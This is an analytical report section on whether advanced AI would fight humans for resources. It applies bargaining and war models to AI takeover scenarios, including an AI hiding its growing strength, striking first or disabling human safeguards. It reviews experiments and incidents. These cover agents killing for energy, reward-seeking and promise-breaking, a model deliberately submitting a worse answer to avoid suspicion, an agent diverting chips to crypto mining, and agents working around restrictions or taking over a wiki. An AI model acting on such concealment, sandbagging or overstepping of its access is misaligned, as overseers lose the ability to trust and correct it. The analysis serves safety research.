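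Data centres' use of water and land matters mainly to the places near them. Lawrence Berkeley researchers estimated that US data centres used 66 billion litres of water for cooling in 2023, about 3% of what the country's golf courses used for irrigation in 2020. Power stations used several times as much water to generate the data centres' electricity. But even a small share of national use can strain a dry town's supply. Meta originally planned a campus in Louisiana that would cover about 9 square kilometres and could eventually draw 5 gigawatts. At that density, all the data centres operating in 2024 would fit into an area slightly smaller than Paris. Running them on solar power alone would take around 1,200 square kilometres of panels.

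PJM's prices show on a small scale how new demand for a scarce resource can make a necessity more expensive for everyone else. But the bidders are companies that buy electricity to serve paying customers, as an aluminium smelter's owner does. This is competition for energy rather than conflict with AI, because no AI is acquiring electricity for its own goals.

Governments can still change the terms. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator ordered new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, so that other customers don't have to pay for unused power lines. In December 2025 Ireland's regulator decided that large new data centres must provide enough generating or storage capacity to match their demand.

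## Game-theory models of war and bargaining between humans and AI

Regulators in Ohio and Ireland can set terms for data centres because the companies that own them can't defeat the state, but a superintelligence might be able to. Premise 7 is that no deal, law or rival would restrain it. People often defend this by asking why a strong AI would bargain for resources it could simply take. One reason is that taking them by force destroys some of what both sides want.

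### Why even a strong AI might prefer a deal

Political scientists have long studied the same puzzle about countries. War costs the winner something too, so if two governments could foresee the result, both would gain by agreeing on something like it without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, turned this observation into a simple model. Two sides want the same resources, worth 100 in total. If they fight, the winner takes everything and each side pays a cost. Let p be the AI's chance of winning, a its cost and h humanity's cost. On average, war leaves the AI with 100p − a and people with 100(1 − p) − h. Both sides therefore prefer a peaceful split to war if it gives the AI between

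100p − a and 100p + h

Suppose an AI and humanity could fight over resources worth 100, with the winner taking all of them. The AI would win with probability 0.9, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 5 and people's by 8. War is then worth 90 − 5 = 85 to the AI and 10 − 8 = 2 to people, so any split that gives the AI between 85 and 98 is better for both than fighting.

The width of this range, 13, is the total that the two sides would lose by fighting. A stronger AI still has a reason to make a deal, but it can insist on worse terms for people. If it would win with probability 0.999 and lose only 0.01 in the process, it would refuse any split that left people more than 0.11. Whether people could live on that depends on what is being divided. Most of humanity would starve with 0.11% of today's farmland and electricity, but 0.11% of the Sun's output is over two million times the sunlight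 that reaches Earth.

The model measures each side's losses from war relative to what it could gain. An AI with a limited goal that it has nearly achieved has little to gain from winning, so its relative losses are large and the range of deals both sides would prefer to war is wide. The model also assumes that neither side likes to gamble. Fearon finds this plausible for political leaders, since one who kept betting the country on wars would eventually lose it. An AI might have stranger preferences. If having 98% of the resources were worth less than 85% as much to it as having all of them, it would reject every split that people preferred to war. It might have such preferences if it cared mostly about ensuring that nobody could ever switch it off.

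### How bargaining fails

Wars still happen, and Fearon considers three explanations that don't require anyone to be irrational: private information, goods that can't be divided, and commitment problems.

Private information can prevent a deal when one side doesn't know how strong the other is. Suppose people think the AI would win with a probability of only 0.7. They expect 30 − 8 = 22 from fighting, so they won't let the AI have more than 78. The AI knows its chance is 0.9 and won't accept less than 85. It could tell people how strong it is, but a weak AI would say the same to get a better deal, so people would have no reason to believe it. Proving its strength could weaken it. If its plan relied on a flaw in the power grid's software, showing people the flaw would let them fix it.

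Disputes can lead to war when the good at stake is hard to divide. France and Prussia, for example, went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because opponents can usually add a payment or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Energy and space are easy to divide, but control of an AI's off switch is not, because people either can shut the AI down or they can't.

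Powell (2006) argues that even with an indivisible good, there are deals that both sides would prefer to war. In the first example, a lottery that gave the AI control with a probability of 92% would be worth 92 to the AI and 8 to people, compared with 85 and 2 from war. But whichever side lost the lottery would have a reason to break the agreement, because it would get nothing by accepting the result and could still expect 85 (for the AI) or 2 (for people) from fighting.

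### Why rapid growth gives both sides a reason to strike

A commitment problem is more dangerous when one side is quickly getting stronger. Suppose the AI would win a war with probability 0.3 today but 0.9 next year. The costs are the same as before, and nearly all the value of the resources lies in later years. If people attack now, they can expect 70 − 8 = 62. If they wait, the AI will insist on at least 85 next year, leaving people at most 15.

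The AI would promise people 65 to prevent an attack, because a war today would leave it with only 25. But nothing would make it keep that promise next year. To prevent the attack without relying on a promise, it would have to hand over at least 47 now, and an AI that is still weak is unlikely to own that much.

In this example, people do better by attacking if the AI's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 13 percentage points, which equals the two sides' combined costs of fighting. But if the rise took thirty years, people could keep most of the resources in the meantime, which might be worth more to them than a war. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem that lead to war.

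The AI can do the same calculation and see that people have a reason to attack. It might then hide its progress until next year, or attack first if surprise would raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.4 and so its expected gain from 25 to 35. People who discovered either plan would have even more reason to attack. An intelligence explosion could therefore lead to war before it produced a superintelligence, even if both sides would have preferred a deal.

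In principle, an AI could let people examine its goals and confirm that it would keep its word, a guarantee that no government can offer. Nobody can yet reliably examine a neural network's goals to confirm this.

### How the law could make war more likely

People and companies can usually trust each other's promises because courts enforce them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that existing law instead treats an AI as its owner's property, so the owner may delete or retrain it at any time, with the backing of courts and police. The owner also has good reason to do so, since a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%. The AI may therefore expect to lose everything soon, which gives it a reason to act early even if its chances are poor.

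Salib and Goldstein use the word "attack" for anything that would permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. For people, this includes shutting the AI down or changing what it wants. They chose these payoffs to illustrate the problem:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

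In this model, people and an AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true of people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back.

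The game's result depends on the assumption that a surprise attack has a higher payoff than peace, which is false for an AI that would almost certainly lose. Retiring an old model counts as an attack under the game's definition, and companies have done this many times without starting a war. Salib and Goldstein consider the AI of early 2026 too weak to pose this problem. Their model is about "moderate-power" AI, roughly at the human level, which might win a war but would risk a great deal by starting one. The two sides also cannot negotiate in the game, so it leaves out the deals that Fearon's model allows.

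Threatening to punish such an AI would achieve little, because it already expects its owner to delete it and has nothing left to lose. A legal right not to be deleted might help. In one version of the model, people who respect that right still make the AI work for them. The AI gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get from war, and people get 3,500. But this solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it from rebelling. That would leave them with less than 2,999, so they would do better to leave the AI alone and get 3,000, but then it would attack. People would also be tempted to abolish the right later, and the AI would know this.

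### How trade could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm it. Corporations already have these rights. A contract between humans and AI not to destroy each other would be useless, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish that side. Small contracts are easier to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could make either side pay if it cheated. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned. The right to sue would stop people from getting its work for nothing by threatening to damage it.

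In the model, each honest trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by a surprise attack.

Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and write that including it would generally just mean more trades were necessary. But impatience could also limit the total value of trade. If each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, because it came later or because war might break out first, even an endless series of trades would be worth only 3,000. The number of trades per year therefore matters. If the two sides discounted the future by 5% a year, they would need just over 80 trades a year for peace to be worth more than 5,000.

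Another assumption probably makes peace look more attractive than it would be. In the model, a side that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker would keep those earnings and compare the 5,000 only with the trade still to come. It could also use the resources it seized to produce more. So peace lasts only while both sides expect enough valuable trade in the future, even if they have traded peacefully for a long time.

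War remains possible even when trade is more profitable. If one side expects the other to attack, it should attack too, because it would then get 1,000 instead of nothing. The more trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. If trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, the AI should trade only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that people will too. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. To build trust, Salib and Goldstein propose granting the rights before AI becomes dangerous. People would then be giving up the free labour of a system they could still control, which would make their good faith believable.

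The paper cites some evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for a long time have less religious conflict, and about twice as many studies link trade between countries to peace as find the opposite. But Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914. All of this evidence also comes from trade between groups of people, where neither group was about to make the other's work worthless.

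### When AI no longer needs people

One objection to peace through trade is that people may soon have nothing to sell. An AI could buy the land and materials it wants, leaving people with only their labour to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if human labour became worthless to AI, but they think this could take a very long time. Because of comparative advantage, an AI could gain from hiring people however capable it became, as long as its scarcest resource was one that people didn't use.

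Their example is an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it can't use the chips that control repair robots to find primes, so it would rather pay people to look after its servers, since they can live without advanced chips. If it is short of energy instead, its best plan is to take over the power supply and let people "starve in the dark".

In the earlier energy example, a person needs two kilowatt-hours for each hour of work and an AI needs one. If both work equally fast, hiring a person saves the AI an hour of chip time but uses an extra kilowatt-hour. The AI benefits only if it values an hour of chip time more than a kilowatt-hour.

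Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI could build fusion reactors, which would leave it short of chips rather than energy. This might protect people for a while. But an AI with plenty of energy would probably use some of it to make more chips, until an extra chip was worth little more than the resources needed to make it. Heat would also limit how much fusion power the AI could use on Earth without harming people. The argument is therefore strongest if chip production is limited by something people don't need.

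The paper's other answer is that war could be costly even for an AI that no longer needed workers. The cost would be negligible only if the AI could win quickly, with few losses and almost no risk, before people could destroy what it wanted. People could raise the cost by building what the paper calls a "dead hand", a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. In Fearon's model, this would improve the terms people could get. If the AI's cost of war rose from 5 to 20, the most it would agree to leave people would rise from 15 to 30. But the AI might find a way to disable the system first, and it might see its construction as a sign that people were preparing for war.

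Salib and Goldstein admit that rights would make no difference against an AI strong enough to win with negligible losses: "We are dead either way." Trade might even help create such an AI, since an AI could spend its earnings on chips, weapons or political influence. To prevent this, they would bar AI from improving itself without human oversight and from buying weapons, and would require it to share information about its activities. They also oppose giving it a right to copy itself freely, or a right to privacy that would make its strength harder to judge. These rules could slow the shift in power that makes a first strike attractive. But much of that shift now comes from companies improving their own AI, so the rules would have to apply to companies as well.

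If both sides could foresee when AI would stop needing people, trade would face the same commitment problem as other deals. The paper notes that its peaceful outcome depends on trade having no fixed end. If an attacker could keep its past earnings, the AI would gain from a surprise attack once fewer than 1,667 trades remained, and people would have a reason to strike before then. The AI might still hold back to protect property rights in general, as Assadi expects, but no longer to preserve trade.

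### An AI with a control problem of its own

These models don't explain how the AI became strong. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts with an AI that has no power and wants to make paperclips. It lives in a "jungle economy", where the strong take what they want from the weak. People's strengths range from 0 to 1. The AI starts at 0 and must invest resources c(s) to reach strength s, but it can then take everything that people weaker than s own.

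Suppose that people own 100 in total, spread evenly across all levels of strength, and that reaching strength s costs the AI c(s). If c(s) = 60s, every increase in strength brings in more than it costs, so the AI continues until it has everything. If c(s) = 200s², it stops at a strength of 0.25. By then it has taken 25 and spent 12.5, and becoming strong enough to rob anyone else would cost more than it gained. An AI that cares nothing for people would therefore leave three-quarters of them alone if power were expensive enough. The model may be too pessimistic because it doesn't let people form an alliance against the AI.

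Gans then argues that the AI might not seek power at all. He assumes that it can become more powerful only by creating another AI specialised in gaining power. That second AI would be stronger than its maker and would want power rather than paperclips, so it would take its maker's resources too. The first AI would face the same control problem that people face with AI. A superintelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and not build the second AI. It would still build AIs that only do research, because they could not take anything from it. It would then have to trade for whatever it wanted, which would leave nobody worse off.

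The conclusion depends on that assumption about how an AI becomes powerful. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals, and says his paper can't settle whether this is possible. An AI might also get help from exact copies of itself, which would at least begin with the same goals. People's behaviour is another reason to doubt the conclusion. Many developers openly worry about losing control of AI but build more powerful systems anyway, partly because they expect a competitor to do it if they don't. An AI with rivals might take the same risk.

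### Rivalry between AIs

Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as a single player. They think this may be realistic, since millions of copies with the same goals could act as one. If AIs have different goals and compete, people can lose their resources even if every AI would prefer to spare them.

Suppose two equally strong AIs are competing for resources worth 100, and each values human survival at 4. If only one seizes the land people live on, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%.

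| | Rival spares people | Rival takes the land |
|---|---|---|
| **AI spares people** | 54 | 40 |
| **AI takes the land** | 60 | 50 |

The numbers are the first AI's expected payoffs, and its rival faces the same choice. Each AI does better by taking the land, whatever the other does. So both take it, people die, and each AI gets 50, although both would have preferred the 54 they would each have got if both had spared people.

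The race also uses up resources. In a standard model by the economist Gordon Tullock, each contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Two equal rivals together spend half the prize's value trying to win it, and ten spend 90%. AIs competing on Earth would put much of that spending into mines, factories and power stations, which would take land and energy from people and heat the planet. This helps explain why Christiano considers fighting between AIs the most likely way for a takeover to kill billions of people.

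AIs would have the same reason as countries to avoid a wasteful war. They might also be better than countries at keeping agreements, perhaps by jointly building a successor that served both their goals. In the land example, an agreement would save people because both AIs value human survival. If neither valued it, the two could make peace by dividing up everything people own.

Rivalry between AIs could also help people. A weaker AI might warn them about a stronger AI's plans in exchange for legal protection or the use of their chip factories. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* thinks a powerful, unified agent that cared nothing for people would plausibly try to take control, but finds the result hard to predict if the agent were less unified or only partly misaligned. The commenter adds that social scientists usually regard war as damaging to those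 who fight it, which makes a compromise with people more plausible.

### Wars that people might start

In the example of the fast-growing AI, people attack because they expect a worse deal later. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres raises the possibility that some would fight because they reject rule by AI on any terms. Torres is responding to *AI 2040*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which people first make AI trustworthy and then willingly hand over all power to it. Torres argues that supporters of such plans haven't thought seriously about the transition, because almost none of the 8.3 billion people alive want AI to rule them. Torres presents such fighting as a hypothesis and personally supports only debate and persuasion.

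US polling gives some support to the claim about public opinion. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports on a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 Americans, which found that they don't see Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as positive. But disliking a future is very different from being willing to fight against it, and most people who dislike their government never take up arms.

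However, a war wouldn't need majority support. Fearon's model treats each side as a single decision-maker, but a small armed group could attack a data centre on its own. Some of its members might think that no amount of wealth could make up for being ruled by machines. For them, control would be an indivisible good, so no division of land or energy would satisfy them.

Such a war could break out even if premises 5 and 6 were false, because people might rebel against an AI that valued them and did not want more energy. It would begin as a fight over who rules, but it could become a fight over resources if the two sides attacked each other's power supplies.

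If a handover of power were permanent, opponents would also have to act before they lost power. A government that expected a rival country to put a superintelligence in charge of its army might likewise attack while it still had a chance of winning. Handing over power in small steps that voters could reverse would make an early attack less attractive, but only if people kept the physical means to take control back.

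## Experiments on AI agents and incidents in real use

The models of war and bargaining start with an AI that already wants people's resources. Researchers can test whether existing systems try to get more resources than their tasks require, and how they behave when resources are scarce. Most of these tests use agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running programs, spending a budget or visiting websites.

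### Agents that need energy to survive

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a grid where every step used energy and any agent that ran out died. The prompt included the rules but no instruction to survive. The agents could collect energy, reproduce, give energy away, or kill another agent and take its energy.

In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and the grid held no other energy. Standing still used one unit a step, so an agent could last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour could at best roughly double that. Masumori and Ikegami ran the test on eight models, with and without a sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game.

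| Model | Trials with an attack | Same, with the "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other GPT and Claude models | 0% | 0% |

By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy to its neighbour in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that language models pick up survival instincts from human writing, and that larger models are more aggressive. Their results contradict the claim about size, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

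The samples also look very small, probably six trials per condition, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. If the "game" sentence made no difference, a gap as large as GPT-4o's (five attacks in six trials versus one in six) would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

A bigger problem is that the prompt suggested the violence. It listed killing others for their energy as an option, and the form the agents filled in at every step had a line for naming a victim. Replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" gave similar results, but attacking was still a listed option. The theory of instrumental convergence is about agents that work out for themselves that taking resources would help, which an agent choosing from a list of suggestions hasn't done.

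In another test, the agents had 20 steps to fetch treasure. When the only route crossed poison that, according to the prompt, would soon kill them, GPT-4o followed the instruction in a third of trials, compared with every trial when the route was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went into the poison every time. They may have prioritized the task over survival, or they may just have followed the prompt. Neither explanation fits the idea that more capable models have a stronger survival instinct.

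A larger simulation, with up to 60 agents, is more relevant to premise 5, that more resources always serve an AI's goals. Once GPT-4.1-mini agents had plenty of energy and had reached the limit on reproduction, they mostly stayed where they were, as if they had enough. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, in the same world and with the same prompt.

An earlier simulation, GovSim, measured restraint. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced it in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents share a resource that grows back, such as the fish in a lake. Each month they choose privately how much to take and then talk. Suppose a full lake holds 100 tonnes of fish and the stock doubles each month up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake is full again a month later. If each takes 15, 25 remain and the stock recovers only to 50, so taking 15 each again would empty the lake.

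Most of the models of that time emptied the lake. Even the best kept the resource going for the full year in fewer than 54% of simulations. The models did much better when the prompt included the amount that each agent could take before the stock began to shrink, as in the prompt quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). That suggests much of the overfishing came from poor foresight rather than greed, and a more capable model should make fewer such mistakes. But Piatti and colleagues point out that even a purely selfish agent has to leave fish in the lake if it wants to catch more later. An AI could therefore manage a resource perfectly and still leave none of it for people.

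### Agents working for different people

In ordinary use, agents compete on behalf of the people who sent them. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this with up to five recent models in 77 scenarios, usually running each scenario 20 times per arrangement. They compared a single coordinator, an agent that served everyone, with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could send each other messages. The scenarios had four settings: a computing budget, a queue of software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group bookings or food orders. Claude Opus 5 had these results in three of them:

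| Setting and measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software queue, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

The clinic figures are for scenarios in which the facts about a patient arrived over several calls.

The computing budget comes closest to a struggle over resources. Between 4 and 16 researchers each gave an agent a list of jobs, and the budget was too small to cover all the jobs. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens, the units companies use to measure a model's output, but the budget was 100 million.

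Some agents took from others by stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent. Agents running GPT-5.6 and Qwen models did this about four to seven times per run, those running Claude Sonnet 5 did it 0.6 times per run, and those running Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The counts are somewhat uncertain because a Claude model judged whether the other agent had consented, and nobody checked its judgements against a person's.

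But most of the lost value seems to have come from agents doing too little. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol's took some action, but in teams of 16 only 10% and 25% did. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs they never finished. In the clinic, agents were if anything too reluctant to move routine appointments to fit in urgent patients. When Opus 5's agents missed a deadline, it was usually because they had booked the urgent patient for a later day instead. Clearer instructions raised the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, which was higher than the coordinator's.

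The group orders looked more like a conflict. One person would make a request, such as having only a side dish, and in 65% to 77% of runs another agent made at least one change that went against it. Yet the agent that placed the order had often not seen the request. Someone had sent it in nearly every run, but it reached the agent's working memory in time in only about half to two-thirds of them. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failures with a rule that agents must read their messages before checking out. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% when they reran the failures without the rule.

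These agents compete for resources mostly because they coordinate badly, and fairly simple rules fix much of the problem. This is weak evidence for a conflict between AI and people, since every agent was trying to help someone. It gives more support to premise 7, that no deal, law or rival would restrain AI, because somebody has to impose the rules. Paliskara and colleagues warn that agents may meet where nobody has appointed a leader or written instructions.

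Identical agents also have trouble sharing because the same information can lead every copy to the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, a 2026 paper, describes a test in which nine jobs were waiting for two facilities, one with room for six and the other with room for two. When the agents all saw a record of success at the larger facility, they all chose it in every one of 24 trials, and they finished six jobs when eight were possible. Salib and Goldstein thought that millions of copies of an AI might act as a single player, but copies that think alike can still interfere with one another.

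### Unrequested steps towards power

Other tests give an agent an ordinary job and check whether it also does something that would increase its power. *InstrumentalEval*, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, includes tasks such as making money. In one case, a model given that task tried to copy itself without being asked. Omohundro predicted this kind of behaviour in 2008. But a short description of a situation in which copying itself would be useful can also act as a hint to the model.

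Later tests have used more realistic work and found less power-seeking. In *SysAdmin* (2026), models managed computer systems, a job that gives an agent many chances to extend its own access. An AI judge checked the records of 2,800 completed tasks for signs of self-preservation, resource acquisition, concealment and similar behaviour. It flagged 51 tasks (1.82%) for power-seeking, and a second check agreed on only 40 of them.

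*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested models on seven realistic tasks in which breaking a rule offered a useful shortcut, with 168 runs per model. Violations were rare, and a few models and tasks accounted for most of them. The violation rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the task was impossible without breaking the rule. Telling the agent that success was critical made no comparable difference. The study found no direct evidence of agents planning against their users.

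That pattern looks more like determination to finish a job than a wish for power. An agent that always wanted more resources would have a reason to take them even when it could finish the job honestly, but agents seldom took them in that situation. This is only somewhat reassuring, because an AI with an enormous task, like Minsky's machine, could need enormous resources to complete it, though people can choose which tasks to give it.

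### What training makes more common

Premise 6, that AI does not value human survival enough to give up resources for it, rests largely on the idea that training can give a system goals its developers did not intend. One such goal could be a high score. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

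In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Alexander Meinke (2026) of the safety lab Apollo Research distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from "reward-hacking", which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. For example, a program learned to spin a boat in circles in a racing game because this earned points. It hacked the reward without seeking it, since it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model might consider cheating on a programming test but do the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably notice. This model looks well behaved, but it is seeking reward without hacking it.

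*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set of documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. If a model's style matched the grader's preference both times, the model gave more weight to the grader than to its developers.

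Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the documents set the grader against the company's leadership, users or European law. This rise was clear on some tests but doubtful on others. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, the results changed much less during training, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to anything they had read.

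Coding style is harmless, but Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. With about 300 runs per condition, it broke the promise this often:

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
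| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would score well, but much less honest when it believed honesty would score badly. The gap between these two conditions also widened in a second test, in which models could falsify reports to regulators.

These versions of o3 were never released to the public, and safety training might have changed the result. Reward-seeking also seems to depend on how a model is trained. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

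Why would it spread in some runs? The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts what training will do with a rule taken from population genetics. With each batch of attempts, a behaviour gains strength in proportion to

π × Ā

where π is the share of attempts that include the behaviour and Ā measures how much better than average those attempts score. After fitting a single constant to one training run, Beam's developers used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79.

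Under this rule, a behaviour that never occurs in training can't spread, however useful it would be, and a rare one spreads slowly at first. Likewise, punishing a bad behaviour hardly weakens it if it seldom occurs in training.

The rule also suggests why broad training might favour reward-seeking. Suppose each kind of task has its own trick, which a model uses in 10% of its attempts at that task. Suppose also that the model thinks about the grader in only 1% of attempts, and that this helps equally on every task. With one kind of task, the trick gains strength ten times as fast as thinking about the grader. With 100 kinds, each trick appears in only 0.1% of all attempts, so thinking about the grader gains strength ten times as fast as any one trick. The two gain strength at the same rate with ten kinds of task, or with 100 if the model initially thinks about the grader in only 0.1% of attempts.

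Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several labs, extends this kind of reasoning into a general framework for measuring what makes traits more or less common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in a toy model, where reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is diverse enough, even if it is very rare at first.

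Gathering resources could spread in the same way if it helped with nearly every training task. The people who design the tasks control whether it does. If an agent has a fixed budget and gains nothing from a larger one, this mechanism would not lead it to want more. If extra computing or access raises its score on thousands of different tasks, a habit of acquiring them first could become as general as an interest in the grader. This is a more concrete basis for premise 5 than the theorems about agents with random goals, and developers could test it by measuring how often agents gather resources at each stage of training.

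A model that pursues a high score wouldn't necessarily pursue vast resources, because a test has a maximum score. But Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeker might eventually try to seize control of the process that hands out rewards. It would then have a reason to acquire more power to keep people from taking back control, as with other goals that can be fully satisfied.

### Incidents outside tests

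The closest thing so far to an AI taking resources for itself happened at the Chinese company Alibaba. An experimental agent called ROME diverted some of the chips it was being trained on to mining cryptocurrency, and made an outside connection it had no permission to make. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts that neither action was part of its task. Wang and colleagues, who built ROME, first reported the incident in a 2025 paper. They initially took the security alerts for an ordinary break-in, then found that the alerts coincided with particular training episodes and that no prompt had asked for mining.

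Money helps with almost any goal, so mining is the kind of behavior one would expect from Bostrom's list. It also did nothing for an ordinary programming task, so it is harder to explain as an excessive effort to complete one. But mining code and reports of hackers mining on other people's servers are common online, and a model trained on such text might reproduce the pattern without any purpose for the money. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing whether the agent had a way to spend the coins and ever tried to. If mining didn't raise the agent's scores, Beam's rule implies that further training would not have made it more common.

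Anthropic's incidents fit the other pattern, in which an agent won't give up on its task. In October 2026, the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

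A false tip gives an AI no energy, money or lasting power, so the incidents matter more for premise 7. The tip came from a small model controlled by a company that specialises in safety, yet it took about two months for anyone to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The episodes also support Yudkowsky's view that companies will end up with persistent agents because they train for persistence. Grace expected customers to avoid systems that caused unwelcome surprises. Anthropic moved in that direction by restricting the tests, but it did not withdraw the model.

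Other cases involve several agents. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate, though it is unclear whether the agents or their set-up were at fault. Paliskara and colleagues cite a case of misalignment among agents that all shared one goal, solving a security task. The agents took over a public wiki, which was somebody else's resource, and used it because it was useful for the task.

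The amounts of resources in these incidents are tiny. Even an agent that secretly ran a thousand chips at a kilowatt each would use only one megawatt, or one part in 20 million of humanity's energy use. But even trivial amounts would be strong evidence of a persistent drive to acquire resources if an agent kept collecting money or computing power after finishing its task, and did so on many unrelated tasks. Neither the ROME case nor Claude's actions on websites shows this pattern.

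### What good behaviour can reveal about stronger systems

Many models can tell when they are being tested, which makes both good and bad behaviour harder to interpret. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour less often when it was told it was in a game. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as a sign that its aggression was real, because it fought when it thought its life was at stake. But the original prompt also read like a survival story, and the model may have been playing a role typical of such stories.

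Awareness of a test can hide a problem as well as exaggerate one. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a choice between the grader and the user as a trap, and picked the user because an evaluator would want to see that. They also recount a case from Anthropic's documentation that a person reading only the final answer would have missed. A Claude Mythos model had obtained the correct answers without permission, and it deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

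Hidden reasoning makes this problem worse. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that it was thinking about graders in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Their method avoids part of the problem because it changes what a model believes instead of telling it something in the prompt. It works less well if the model realises that the whole set-up is artificial.

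The number of test runs also limits what an experiment can show. If a model broke no rules in 168 runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 1.8%, at 95% confidence. With 2,800 clean runs, the upper limit would be about 0.1%. At that rate, a model doing ten million tasks a day would break rules 10,000 times a day. Society can absorb that many small violations, as it does with human employees, but a superintelligence might need only one successful attempt to take control.

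Tarsney's results suggest that the reasons to seek power are strongest for an AI with a real chance of near-absolute power, and no agent in an experiment has had that chance. An agent that doesn't interfere with other people's jobs when sharing a computing budget might also leave the planet's resources to humans, or it might have held back only because it had little to gain. Misbehaviour by weak systems is also hard to extrapolate, because some of it comes from confusion, poor foresight or unread messages, which more capable models should overcome.

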